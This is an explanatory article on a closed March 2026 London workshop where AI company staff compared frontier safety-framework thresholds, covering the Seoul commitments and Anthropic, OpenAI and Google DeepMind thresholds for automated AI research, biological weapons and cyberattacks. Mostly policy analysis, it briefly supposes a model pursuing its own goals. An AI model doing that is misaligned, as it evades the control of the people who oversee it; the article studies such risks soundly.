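# The Frontier Safety Frameworks Coordination Workshop, London, March 2026

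## Company safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments, 2023 to early 2025

In March 2026 the French AI safety centre CeSIA and the research organisation FAR.AI held a closed workshop at the London Alignment Workshop, a gathering of AI safety researchers. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI developers compared the risk thresholds in their companies' safety frameworks and discussed harmonizing their definitions so that the same model would trigger the same response at each company. The only known direct account of the meeting is an entry in the CV of CeSIA's director.

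The thresholds differed because each company set its own. A few companies drew up frameworks on their own initiative from September 2023. In May 2024 a larger group jointly promised to publish frameworks too, with each company choosing its thresholds.

### How a framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests its most capable models for, and what it will do if a model reaches a stated level of danger. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously, while a minority add risks such as discrimination at scale. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall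 and Masterson) divides the frameworks' content into risk assessment, risk mitigation and governance.

Suppose a fictional company, Northgate, has trained a new model. The cyber section of its framework sets a capability threshold, which is a stated level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. The model reaches this threshold if it can break into an ordinary firm's computer network from start to finish without human help. To test this, Northgate's engineers build a copy of an office network and let the model attack it twenty times. The model succeeds seven times. Five successes are enough under the framework, so the model has reached the threshold.

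Northgate must now move the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) to more secure storage and add filters that block requests for help with attacks. Outside testers then spend two weeks trying to get past the filters. If they fail, Northgate releases the model with the filters on. If they get through, Northgate holds the model back while it repairs the filters, and does not release it if no repair works.

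Almost every step in this story involves a choice that Northgate could have made differently. With the line at ten successes, the same model would have gone out with no new safeguards. A more cautious firm might have acted at three, because testers can fail to draw out everything a model is able to do, and because models often improve between one round of tests and the next. (Real frameworks differ on the size of this safety margin, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.)

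Suppose a rival, Southgate, has an identical model but a different kind of threshold, which is met only if the model would add severe damage beyond what attackers would cause anyway. Southgate's staff look at the same seven successes and judge that criminals with these skills are already common. They release the model without filters, and both companies have still followed their own frameworks.

Southgate's line comes closer to a risk threshold, a stated level of risk that a company treats as unacceptable. Few companies state one outright. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that readers often have to infer risk thresholds from how a company responds to risk, such as by restricting access or delaying a release. The report attributes this to a lack of clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable and for linking a model's abilities to that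 level.

Real decisions have also been less clear-cut than Northgate's. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models after internal tests. Bengio and colleagues report that each company did so as a precaution, because the tests could not rule out that the model might help someone create a biological weapon. Companies writing frameworks also have to decide how much doubt should be enough to trigger stronger safeguards, and two companies can easily decide differently.

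### What the companies promised at Seoul

Governments began to press for such policies in 2023. Before the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November that year, the British hosts encouraged developers to publish details of their safety policies, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Britain co-hosted a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments that companies made there were inspired by the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. The three competitors had designed those frameworks separately.

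The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, with sixteen signatories. The commitments are voluntary and fill eight numbered paragraphs. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, holds an archived copy of the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

**Thresholds.** Under paragraph II, each company sets out thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable". It checks whether a model has breached them and how close a model has come. It also explains how it chose them and gives specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. The paragraph doesn't list the severe risks or specify a level of harm. A note at the end permits thresholds based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other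 relevant factors. Northgate and Southgate would therefore both be keeping the promise. According to the note, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the note doesn't specify whether anyone outside the company should be able to do so.

Paragraph IV has the firmest language in the Seoul commitments. Companies will continue to develop and deploy a model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme, if no mitigation can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company sets its own thresholds, selects its own mitigations and assesses the remaining risk itself, so a company that sets its thresholds high enough will never have to stop.

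Under the Seoul commitments, companies should define their thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. The sixteen signatories were headquartered in several countries, including the United States, France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, so this input could make their thresholds diverge as easily as converge. Under Paragraph VIII, companies should explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing risks and the framework itself. Taken alone, that paragraph would allow a company to comply by publishing a statement that nobody outside it had taken part.

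The companies agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France. They also agreed to keep the public informed about how they were implementing the frameworks, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They would share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. They could change their approach as the science developed, but they had to explain any change publicly, whether it loosened or tightened a threshold.

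A few phrases in the commitments point towards convergence. Companies will "contribute to and take into account" emerging best practice and international standards, and their thresholds should fit relevant international agreements that bind their home governments. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The governments had agreed to work on proposals over the following months, so companies had to start drafting their frameworks without shared thresholds to copy.

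### The November 2024 conference

Six months after Seoul, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, brought companies and researchers together to work on the frameworks. The invitation-only conference took place in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November. The call for submissions, published in the institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, invited companies to present drafts for feedback. One suggested topic was thresholds for intolerable risk, including how companies currently define them, how anyone could check that they are adequate, whether they should rest on model capabilities alone, and who should set them and why.

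The companies had in effect answered that last question in their own favour at Seoul, but the organisers reopened it within months, with the companies present.

The guest list is partly public because of a freedom of information request. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) describes a closed event held primarily for the signatories, with places for researchers who had done relevant high-quality work. It names more than forty organisations, including the EU AI Office, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, RAND and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. FAR.AI is not on the list, and CeSIA does not appear under that name. The list dates from early October, so either could have been invited later.

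Much less information is available about the results. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives 100 participants and 51 accepted papers, and mentions debate, "several areas of consensus" and directions for future work. GovAI's summary does not name these areas or record any shared view among participants on who should set thresholds, or at what level.

Few frameworks existed for the participants to compare in any case. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that had published or announced one by November 2025, over half of them in 2025, so at most five had done so when the conference met. The participants mainly discussed how to write frameworks. By the time of the London workshop sixteen months later, companies had finished texts to compare.

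### The Paris deadline and the count since

The companies had promised to publish their frameworks by the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The Seoul text named no body to collect the frameworks there, compare them or record who was late. The British government did update the list of signatories, adding four names on 7 February, days before the summit. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, identified them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

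Outsiders kept count of the frameworks, chiefly METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from shortly after the summit lists eleven, with xAI's still marked as a draft and Nvidia among the companies that had yet to publish. Nvidia published its framework soon afterwards, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) lists twelve.

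The same twelve companies had frameworks in December 2025. Bengio and colleagues correctly write that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but on METR's count all of that growth came by March. The deadline seems to have prompted companies that were willing to publish, but nothing persuaded the others to do so after it passed. The table combines the signatory lists with the later version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

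| | Framework published by December 2025 | No framework published |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed in May 2024** | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| **Joined by February 2025** | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, which METR does not count as a framework. All three Chinese signatories are in the right-hand column, as is Mistral, whose home country, France, hosted the summit. A harmonization effort that starts from published thresholds therefore has no thresholds to use for eight of the twenty companies.

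Publishing a policy did not guarantee that it contained what the company had promised. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 METR review of the twelve policies, which found that nine contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve include some accountability mechanism. The three policies without capability thresholds may not breach the commitments, since the Seoul text allowed other kinds of threshold. The four without conditions for halting development are harder to reconcile with paragraph IV.

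*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the same number of frameworks on quality and was harsher. It found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has kept them. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that matched the best existing practice among its peers on every point would score 54 per cent. Incentives are part of the problem. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reviews the work of Jonas Schuett, a GovAI researcher who has pointed out that pausing development is expensive enough to tempt companies into superficial compliance. He wants internal auditors to check for it.

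The field is young and nobody knows the right thresholds, so there is a case for letting companies differ. Bengio and colleagues suggest that variety may show over time which approaches work best, though it makes coordination harder. Learning from that variety requires someone to compare the results, and Anterola and colleagues, one of whom works at CeSIA, argue that outsiders mostly cannot. They say companies set their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and often rely on internal tests that no third party can check. A company with a weak threshold can then claim to honour much the same commitments as a company with a strict one, which puts the strict company under pressure to relax.

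That last step is a prediction about behaviour, and they offer no case of a company lowering a threshold for this reason. The companies do accept that their safety measures depend on one another. Anthropic has called safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind concedes in its framework that its approach will reduce the risk to society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

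## From a New York pilot to the London workshop, October 2025 to March 2026

CeSIA (the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA) is a Paris think tank that works on severe risks from AI. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-founded it in 2024, leads a team of seven. CeSIA's interest in common thresholds grew out of a campaign aimed at governments. In September 2025 it launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly with The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. A red line is a limit on AI capability or use that its proponents want no developer to cross under any commercial or political circumstances. More than 200 people signed the call, including twelve Nobel laureates and ten former heads of state.

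The call is mainly for governments to agree on such limits, but one sentence, reproduced in CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines* (2025), also calls for red lines to build on and enforce companies' voluntary commitments, so that all advanced AI providers are "accountable to shared thresholds". No such thresholds existed in September 2025.

### The New York pilot

Within weeks CeSIA was discussing the problem with people from the companies. Its partner was AI Safety Connect, which runs invitation-only meetings for ministers, company executives and researchers. They scheduled a closed pilot workshop in New York for Monday 13 October 2025. The invitation, AI Safety Connect's *AI Safety Frontier Lab Coordination Workshop* (2025), limited attendance to ten and was aimed at technical staff who work on safety or test models at AI companies, and at independent researchers and evaluators.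 The organisers applied the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. They also said that invitees would give input but would not represent their employers.

The programme lasted two hours. The organisers set aside half an hour to discuss what makes safety coordination between companies work and what would make a larger series of workshops in 2026 useful. They gave another 45 minutes to red lines, particularly how to define and verify risk thresholds. That was hardly enough time to draft a common threshold, though ten people could say whether they liked the idea. Participants were to discuss frameworks and protocols and leave out proprietary details.

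In a funding proposal that was online in late December 2025, CeSIA wrote that the pilot had produced "a consensus on the need for harmonization". A version from about three weeks earlier mentions the pilot but no consensus. The organisers had planned interactive polling, so the claim may be based on a poll, but no results are public. Even at face value, the claim means only that up to ten people who had accepted an invitation to a workshop on coordination, speaking for themselves, agreed that companies should coordinate. CeSIA does not claim that they agreed on any particular threshold.

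The pilot almost certainly took place in October 2025, although both versions of the proposal date it to October 2024. The invitation gives 2025 and presents the workshop as a follow-up to the Global Call, which did not exist in October 2024. CeSIA's November 2025 research agenda also places the workshop in New York that October.

### CeSIA's plan for the companies

The research agenda proposed merging the thresholds in the published frameworks of the large developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, into one. CeSIA wanted to be able to say that all major labs already support a given minimum red line. It considered many of the companies' own lines weak or vague, and worried that a company could reinterpret a vague line to allow its next model.

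This approach makes agreement easy because no company has to change anything, but the resulting minimum can be no stricter than the laxest company in the comparison. Suppose Northgate, the fictional company from the previous section, strengthens its safeguards when a model succeeds in five attacks out of twenty, while a competitor waits for ten. Both companies act at ten, so ten is the threshold they both already support. This minimum would still be an improvement for companies with no threshold, and Northgate could keep its stricter one.

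In December CeSIA asked donors on Manifund, a funding website, for at least $150,000 to cover the first half of 2026, and for about $400,000 to cover a full year. It described two tracks:

- **Technical harmonization.** CeSIA would bring together the companies' safety teams to write common threshold definitions. It would then work with the EU AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute to get those definitions into regulatory guidelines. One target was Measure 4.1 of the EU Code of Practice, which leaves companies to set their own criteria for acceptable risk.
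- **Diplomacy.** CeSIA would look for a state to champion red lines and aim for a UN General Assembly resolution in September 2026. It considered France the ideal candidate, because France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and has a permanent seat on the Security Council.

CeSIA argued that companies had reason to accept constraints because common rules protect careful companies. A company that holds back a dangerous model can lose business to a rival with a looser threshold. CeSIA gave the example of automated AI research, for which it put OpenAI's threshold at a fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's at a twofold one. If every company had to stop at the same point, stopping would no longer put any one of them at a disadvantage. CeSIA named Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies with an incentive to level the playing field "against less cautious competitors". It added that common rules would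 give companies more certainty about regulation.

That explains fairly well why a careful company would come to a meeting, but does little to explain why a less careful one would. The careful company is protected only if the others adopt the threshold too. As a fallback, if the companies refused to harmonize, CeSIA planned to push the EU AI Office and the government AI safety institutes to set thresholds for them. The proposal was public, so company staff invited to later workshops could have known about this plan, which might have made them keener to reach agreement or more careful about what they said.

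CeSIA also listed seven levels of success, in rising order:

1. CeSIA documents and shares what it does, and gains insights and options.
2. Ministers, senior diplomats and heads of state become more aware of AI risks.
3. A norm takes hold that countries should coordinate risk thresholds, either because major international forums discuss it or because labs sign a shared statement.
4. Better working definitions of risk thresholds are ready for use.
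5. Safety-conscious companies harmonize their thresholds.
6. A G7 statement or UN resolution mentions red lines.
7. A UN resolution starts negotiations by the end of 2026.

Between the two December versions, CeSIA added the shared statement by labs at level 3, so it had evidently begun to think a company workshop might produce a signed text. Level 5 is easier to reach than it looks, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind could reach it between themselves. If they did so while every less cautious competitor carried on as before, the protection argument would fail. The order of the levels is also debatable, since a G7 statement that merely mentions red lines ranks above companies changing their thresholds. That ranking makes sense only if one expects the statement to lead to something binding.

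Nine days before the 3 January deadline, nobody had pledged any money on Manifund. CeSIA reported that Longview Philanthropy had recommended it on 9 December for a grant of $2 million over two years, though none of the money had arrived. It is not known who paid for the London workshop.

### The Singapore workshop

The budget included a "lab harmonization workshop" in Singapore in January 2026, alongside the AAAI conference, a large academic meeting on AI. AI Safety Connect held a workshop that fits this description, the *Frontier Labs AI Safety Workshop*, a closed afternoon meeting in Singapore. The event listing records that 52 people went. AI Safety Connect hosted it with IMDA, the agency behind Singapore's AI safety institute, and CeSIA and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance were "knowledge partners".

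The listing has no date. The organisers described the workshop as preparation for the second version of the Singapore Consensus, an international document on AI safety research priorities. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) dates the scientific exchange for the new edition to May 2026, so the workshop presumably came before that. It was most likely in January, the month given in CeSIA's budget. Singapore also held an AI Research Week that month, and SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026* (2026) lists a session on frontier AI safety during it, on 22 January. No known source confirms the month of the workshop.

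The Singapore meeting was much larger than the New York pilot. The organisers wanted to draw experts from both Western and Eastern labs, which mattered because none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a framework by December 2025. The agenda gave 70 minutes to communication between labs and another 70 to "stress-testing safety thresholds". The stated aim was to build a shared vocabulary and trust between participants, which is much less ambitious than agreeing on common thresholds. No result of the threshold session is publicly known.

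### The London workshop

The London workshop followed in March 2026. Segerie lists it in a short CV entry as the "Frontier Safety Frameworks Coordination Workshop", which CeSIA organised with FAR.AI at the London Alignment Workshop. He names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and "other frontier labs", and gives the activities as comparing risk thresholds and discussing harmonization.

*L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions* (2026), an issue of CeSIA's newsletter, reports that CeSIA had been in London the week before to organise a coordination workshop for staff of leading AI companies and AI safety researchers. It does not name FAR.AI or any participating company, but the city, organiser and kind of participant match the workshop. It also mentions safety researchers from outside the companies, which the CV does not. The CV and the newsletter are the two direct accounts of the workshop, and both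 come from CeSIA. As far as is known, FAR.AI and the companies have not confirmed or disputed either.

According to the newsletter, CeSIA organised the workshop partly because Anthropic had announced that it was dropping its promise to train and deploy models only with safety guarantees in place. In the preceding issue, *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, CeSIA called this Anthropic's flagship commitment and blamed the reversal on competition without rules, in which nobody is willing to accept the disadvantages of acting well. Anterola and colleagues later warned of the same pressure. Anthropic would be a good example of it if CeSIA is right about the company's reasons, but the newsletter offers no evidence about them. As CeSIA describes it, Anthropic dropped a promise to hold models back, which is different from loosening a particular threshold.

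The announcement can explain only the urgency of the meeting, because CeSIA had been planning since at least December to bring the companies' safety teams together to harmonize thresholds. But the timing was awkward for CeSIA's argument, because one of the two companies it had counted on to want common rules had just loosened its own.

Segerie's CV calls the participants "representatives" of their companies, while the newsletter calls them "staff" (*employés* in the French text). At the New York pilot, participants explicitly did not represent their employers. Neither account of London indicates that anyone there could commit a company to a threshold, and a safety researcher normally can't. The CV's use of "risk" may also be imprecise. CeSIA's proposal illustrates diverging risk thresholds with the speed-up of AI research, which is a capability threshold. The participants in London probably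 compared capability thresholds too, since few companies state a level of unacceptable risk.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also the two companies that CeSIA had singled out in December as having something to gain. OpenAI, whose threshold CeSIA had also used in its example, may have been among the "other frontier labs" or absent. If it was absent, the participants discussed harmonization without one of the three companies whose differences CeSIA had set out to reconcile.

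### The host event

FAR.AI is an AI safety research nonprofit founded in 2022, according to its *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). It runs Alignment Workshops for researchers from companies, universities and governments, and over 300 researchers attended the one in San Diego. The London workshop was held on 2 and 3 March 2026 and had more than 200 participants, according to its *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

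Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, opened the event with a talk close to the subject of the side workshop. He argued that solutions exist and that the main obstacle to coordination on AI safety is the lack of a standard. In his view, companies and governments cannot hold one another to account until they share a clear definition of a safe AI system. Borrowing from civil and nuclear engineering, he proposed assurance, auditability and efficiency as the criteria for such a standard. Engineers would meet them by building systems from modules, relying on experimentally confirmed rules of thumb, and testing systems end to end. One of his examples was a pipeline with several layers of defence.

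Full harmonization would need both a common threshold for when companies must act and a safety standard, like Gleave's, for whether their measures are good enough. If Northgate and its competitor both agreed to act at five successful attacks, but the competitor's filters were easy to get past, the two models would still not be equally safe. The talk shows that the head of the co-organising body thought common definitions were what was missing, but it is not evidence of what anyone discussed in the side workshop.

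The main programme also covered regulation. Matthieu Delescluse of the EU AI Office explained how the Code of Practice creates enforceable requirements for developers, and his colleague Simon Möller discussed its implementation and where safety researchers could strengthen it. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative presented a framework for international governance with "actionable red lines". The organisers also had ties to the regulator. CeSIA belongs to a consortium that evaluates the risk of harmful manipulation for the EU AI Office from 2026 to 2028, and FAR.AI was chosen to lead another on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. CeSIA's fallback of having regulators set the thresholds was therefore a plausible threat.

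FAR.AI's summary of the talks lists eight speakers from Google DeepMind and none from Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepMind staff would have been easy to recruit for a side meeting. The only evidence that Anthropic was present in London is Segerie's CV.

### What is not known

FAR.AI does not mention the side workshop in its summary or on its event page, *London Alignment Workshop* (2026). The omission may mean little, because the host event was off the record by default and that rule covered all interactions at the venue. If the side workshop met there, the rule would normally have applied to it too, but the side workshop's location and its own confidentiality rule are unknown.

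No agenda, summary or participant's account of the workshop from CeSIA, FAR.AI or AI Safety Connect is publicly known. The exact day is unknown, though the description of the workshop as "at" the London Alignment Workshop suggests it was on or close to 2 or 3 March. The number of participants and the names of the other companies are also unknown. Most importantly, it is unknown whether the participants agreed on anything, such as a definition, a joint statement or a further meeting.

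Segerie's CV offers a weak hint on that last question. He reports that participants in a workshop on red lines, which CeSIA ran at UNESCO in Paris in February 2026, "reached consensus on political bottlenecks". For London he reports only that participants compared and discussed. People tend to put their results in a CV, so he would probably have mentioned a substantial agreement, unless the participants had promised to keep it quiet.

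A confidential workshop can still publish a summary. On 3 December 2024 Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a closed workshop in Singapore on AI safety testing. More than twenty people from over six countries took part under the Chatham House Rule. Concordia AI (2024) published a readout of views that some participants shared, without attributing them to anyone and with a warning that the participants did not necessarily endorse all of it. A similar readout from London could have recorded which thresholds the participants found hardest to reconcile without identifying anyone. The London discussions were more delicate, since company staff were comparing their own employers' policies with those of competitors. Still, documenting and sharing its work was the lowest of CeSIA's seven levels of success, and the public record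 of the London workshop so far consists of two sentences.

The workshop shared its subject matter with the Seoul commitments, but no known source describes it as part of the Seoul process or as held on behalf of the governments that ran that process. The participants compared thresholds of the kind that companies had promised at Seoul to publish, and the Global Call had asked for red lines that build on such voluntary promises. CeSIA's aims soon went further. Its recruitment post that spring, *The AI Industry Is Where Banking Was in 2006* (2026), compared AI companies to banks that had calibrated their own capital requirements before the financial crisis. CeSIA's goal for the next 18 months was to build the capacity to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones, starting with workable definitions of risk thresholds.

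## The thresholds the companies had to compare

Nobody outside the workshop knows which thresholds the participants discussed, but the published frameworks show what they could have compared. The most relevant frameworks are those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose thresholds CeSIA most wanted to reconcile. OpenAI's attendance is unconfirmed.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February, a week before the workshop, and Anthropic replaced it on 2 April. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), also a version 3.0, dates from 22 September 2025. Google DeepMind dates the next version to 17 April 2026, so version 3.0 still applied in March. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was in its second version, dated 15 April 2025, and no newer version is known to predate the workshop.

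### Five times against two times

CeSIA's main example of diverging thresholds was AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI set its threshold at a fivefold speedup, and Anthropic set its at twofold. AI that speeds up research could produce new dangerous abilities faster than a company can find and control them.

The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches this level if it can either perform as a superhuman research scientist or bring about a new generation of models in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace must last "several months". OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation and four weeks as an example of the faster time, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

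The twofold figure comes from a threshold called AI R&D-5 in the previous version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computation used to train a model with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computation used to train leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, while better algorithms added a factor of 2.8 and improvements made after the main training run added a factor of about 3, which multiply to about 35 a year. The threshold was two years of such progress in one year, or a factor of 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

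Suppose Northgate, the fictional developer, starts using its own model for research and triples its pace, so that a new generation takes just under seven weeks instead of 20. Northgate has then passed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, unless its model also counts as a superhuman research scientist.

Anthropic's threshold looks much stricter here, but the gap depends on what OpenAI means by "several months". Suppose Northgate works at five times the normal pace for three months and then returns to normal. The fast months produce 15 months of progress and the other nine produce nine, for a total of 24 in one year, which is exactly Anthropic's threshold. If OpenAI counted two fast months as "several", Northgate could reach OpenAI's threshold with only 20 months of progress in the year, and OpenAI's threshold would be the stricter one.

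The companies use different baselines for a normal pace, which this calculation doesn't account for. OpenAI's is 2024, and Anthropic's is the average from 2018 to early 2024. If progress in 2024 was already one and a half times that average, OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would be seven and a half times on Anthropic's scale.

The companies also measured different things. OpenAI's threshold uses the time between model generations, but the critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines a generational improvement or explains how to compare one release with another. Anthropic's old threshold used the effective compute of the world's most capable model, whoever had built it. Read literally, it could have been met by a rival's sudden increase in spending on chips, with no AI doing any research.

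### What Anthropic changed in February

CeSIA's example was out of date by the time of the workshop. In version 3.0, Anthropic kept the ratio of two years' progress in one but dropped the calculation behind it. The threshold now applies when Anthropic judges a model capable of fitting two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic no longer specifies effective compute, the 35-fold rate or the thousandfold total. That removes the problem with chips, because the question is now what the model could do. It also leaves outsiders with no number to check. (Anthropic calls this a "risk threshold", although it describes an ability, so CeSIA was not alone in using the term loosely.)

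The consequences of reaching the threshold changed more. Under the old policy, Anthropic required at least enough security to stop a state from stealing the model's weights, and expected to require a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In a footnote, however, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

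Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For automated research, its own plans include ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical development work, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. The recommendations are stricter and say a developer should make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

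Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can make such an argument, it will wait until its protection is at least as good as theirs. Neither situation covers a close race with one careless competitor, which is the problem CeSIA most wanted common thresholds to solve.

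The second promise gave Anthropic a practical reason to attend a workshop like the one in London. To know whether the promise applies, Anthropic has to judge its competitors' safety measures, which would be easier if everyone used the same definitions. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

The policy also provides some support for CeSIA's view that competition drove the change. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this has not happened yet, so it was acting on a prediction. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gives three other reasons: test results were too ambiguous to persuade others to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet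 the highest security requirements alone.

### The response matters as much as the number

Google DeepMind defines its two thresholds for AI research without numbers. The lower one applies when a model has helped make AI progress "substantially" faster than historical rates. The higher one applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. The table shows what each company had in force in early March 2026. Security levels 3 and 4 come from a scale by RAND, an American research organisation, on which higher levels protect against stronger attackers.

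| Company | Threshold for AI research | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model is worth a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
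| Anthropic | The model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | The company's planned security and monitoring, with a delay in two competitive situations |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The model has helped to speed up AI progress substantially | Security level 3, and a reviewed safety argument before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can replace any Google AI research team at similar cost | Security level 4, and the same safety argument |

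Suppose the three companies had identical models that doubled the pace of research. Anthropic would have reached its threshold, Google DeepMind would have to decide whether doubling was "substantial", and OpenAI would be well short of its Critical level. At a sustained fivefold pace, all three would have to act, but only OpenAI, which has the loosest numerical threshold, would have an outright rule to halt development. That rule is less firm than it looks because OpenAI itself writes the standard for ending the halt.

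Agreeing on the speed-up alone would therefore achieve little. If all three companies set the threshold at a threefold speed-up, the same model would still lead one company to stop work and another to strengthen its security.

### Biological weapons

The companies are closer on biological weapons, where all three have a threshold for helping people with little expertise. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can meaningfully help anyone with a basic relevant technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic describes almost the same person, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree, but requires that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind refers to attackers with low to medium resources and requires that the model's help lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Its threshold also covers radiological and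 nuclear weapons.

The baselines differ here too. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. In its previous policy, Anthropic compared it with what an attacker with funding and up to a year could find online in 2023. Version 3.0 of the policy has no baseline in this threshold. A fixed baseline matters because each new model may help only slightly more than the one before, even when the total help has become large.

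The companies' responses are fairly similar. OpenAI requires strong security and protection against misuse before release. Anthropic keeps the protections it introduced in May 2025, including filters that detect dangerous requests and responses. Google DeepMind requires a reviewed argument that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Participants looking for a first common threshold would have had the best chance of finding one here.

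The companies agree less on the next level up. OpenAI would halt development of a model that enabled an expert to create a new threat comparable to the agents in the top US bioterrorism category, which includes smallpox and anthrax. Anthropic's higher level covers weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. A model that helped experts create a new equivalent of anthrax could therefore halt development at OpenAI without reaching Anthropic's higher level. Google DeepMind has no second level for these weapons.

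Two companies could adopt an identically worded threshold and still disagree about whether the same model had reached it, because the risk is hard to measure. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

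### Why a common minimum ends up loose

CeSIA hoped to draw a minimum red line from existing frameworks. That line can be no stricter than the least demanding company's, and which of the three companies is least demanding depends on the response being compared. OpenAI would probably be the first to strengthen security around AI research, because a model needs only to be a very useful assistant to reach OpenAI's High level. The three frameworks share no minimum for a halt, because Anthropic promises a delay only in certain competitive situations and Google DeepMind allows development to continue if security is adequate.

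Cyberattacks are a harder case. OpenAI's High level includes automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, much like Northgate's threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model would add expected harm on a severe scale, which is closer to the test used by Northgate's rival, Southgate. Anthropic's table of thresholds doesn't include cyberattacks, and its previous policy listed them only as a subject for continuing assessment. A minimum that all three companies already supported in March 2026 would have contained no cyber threshold.

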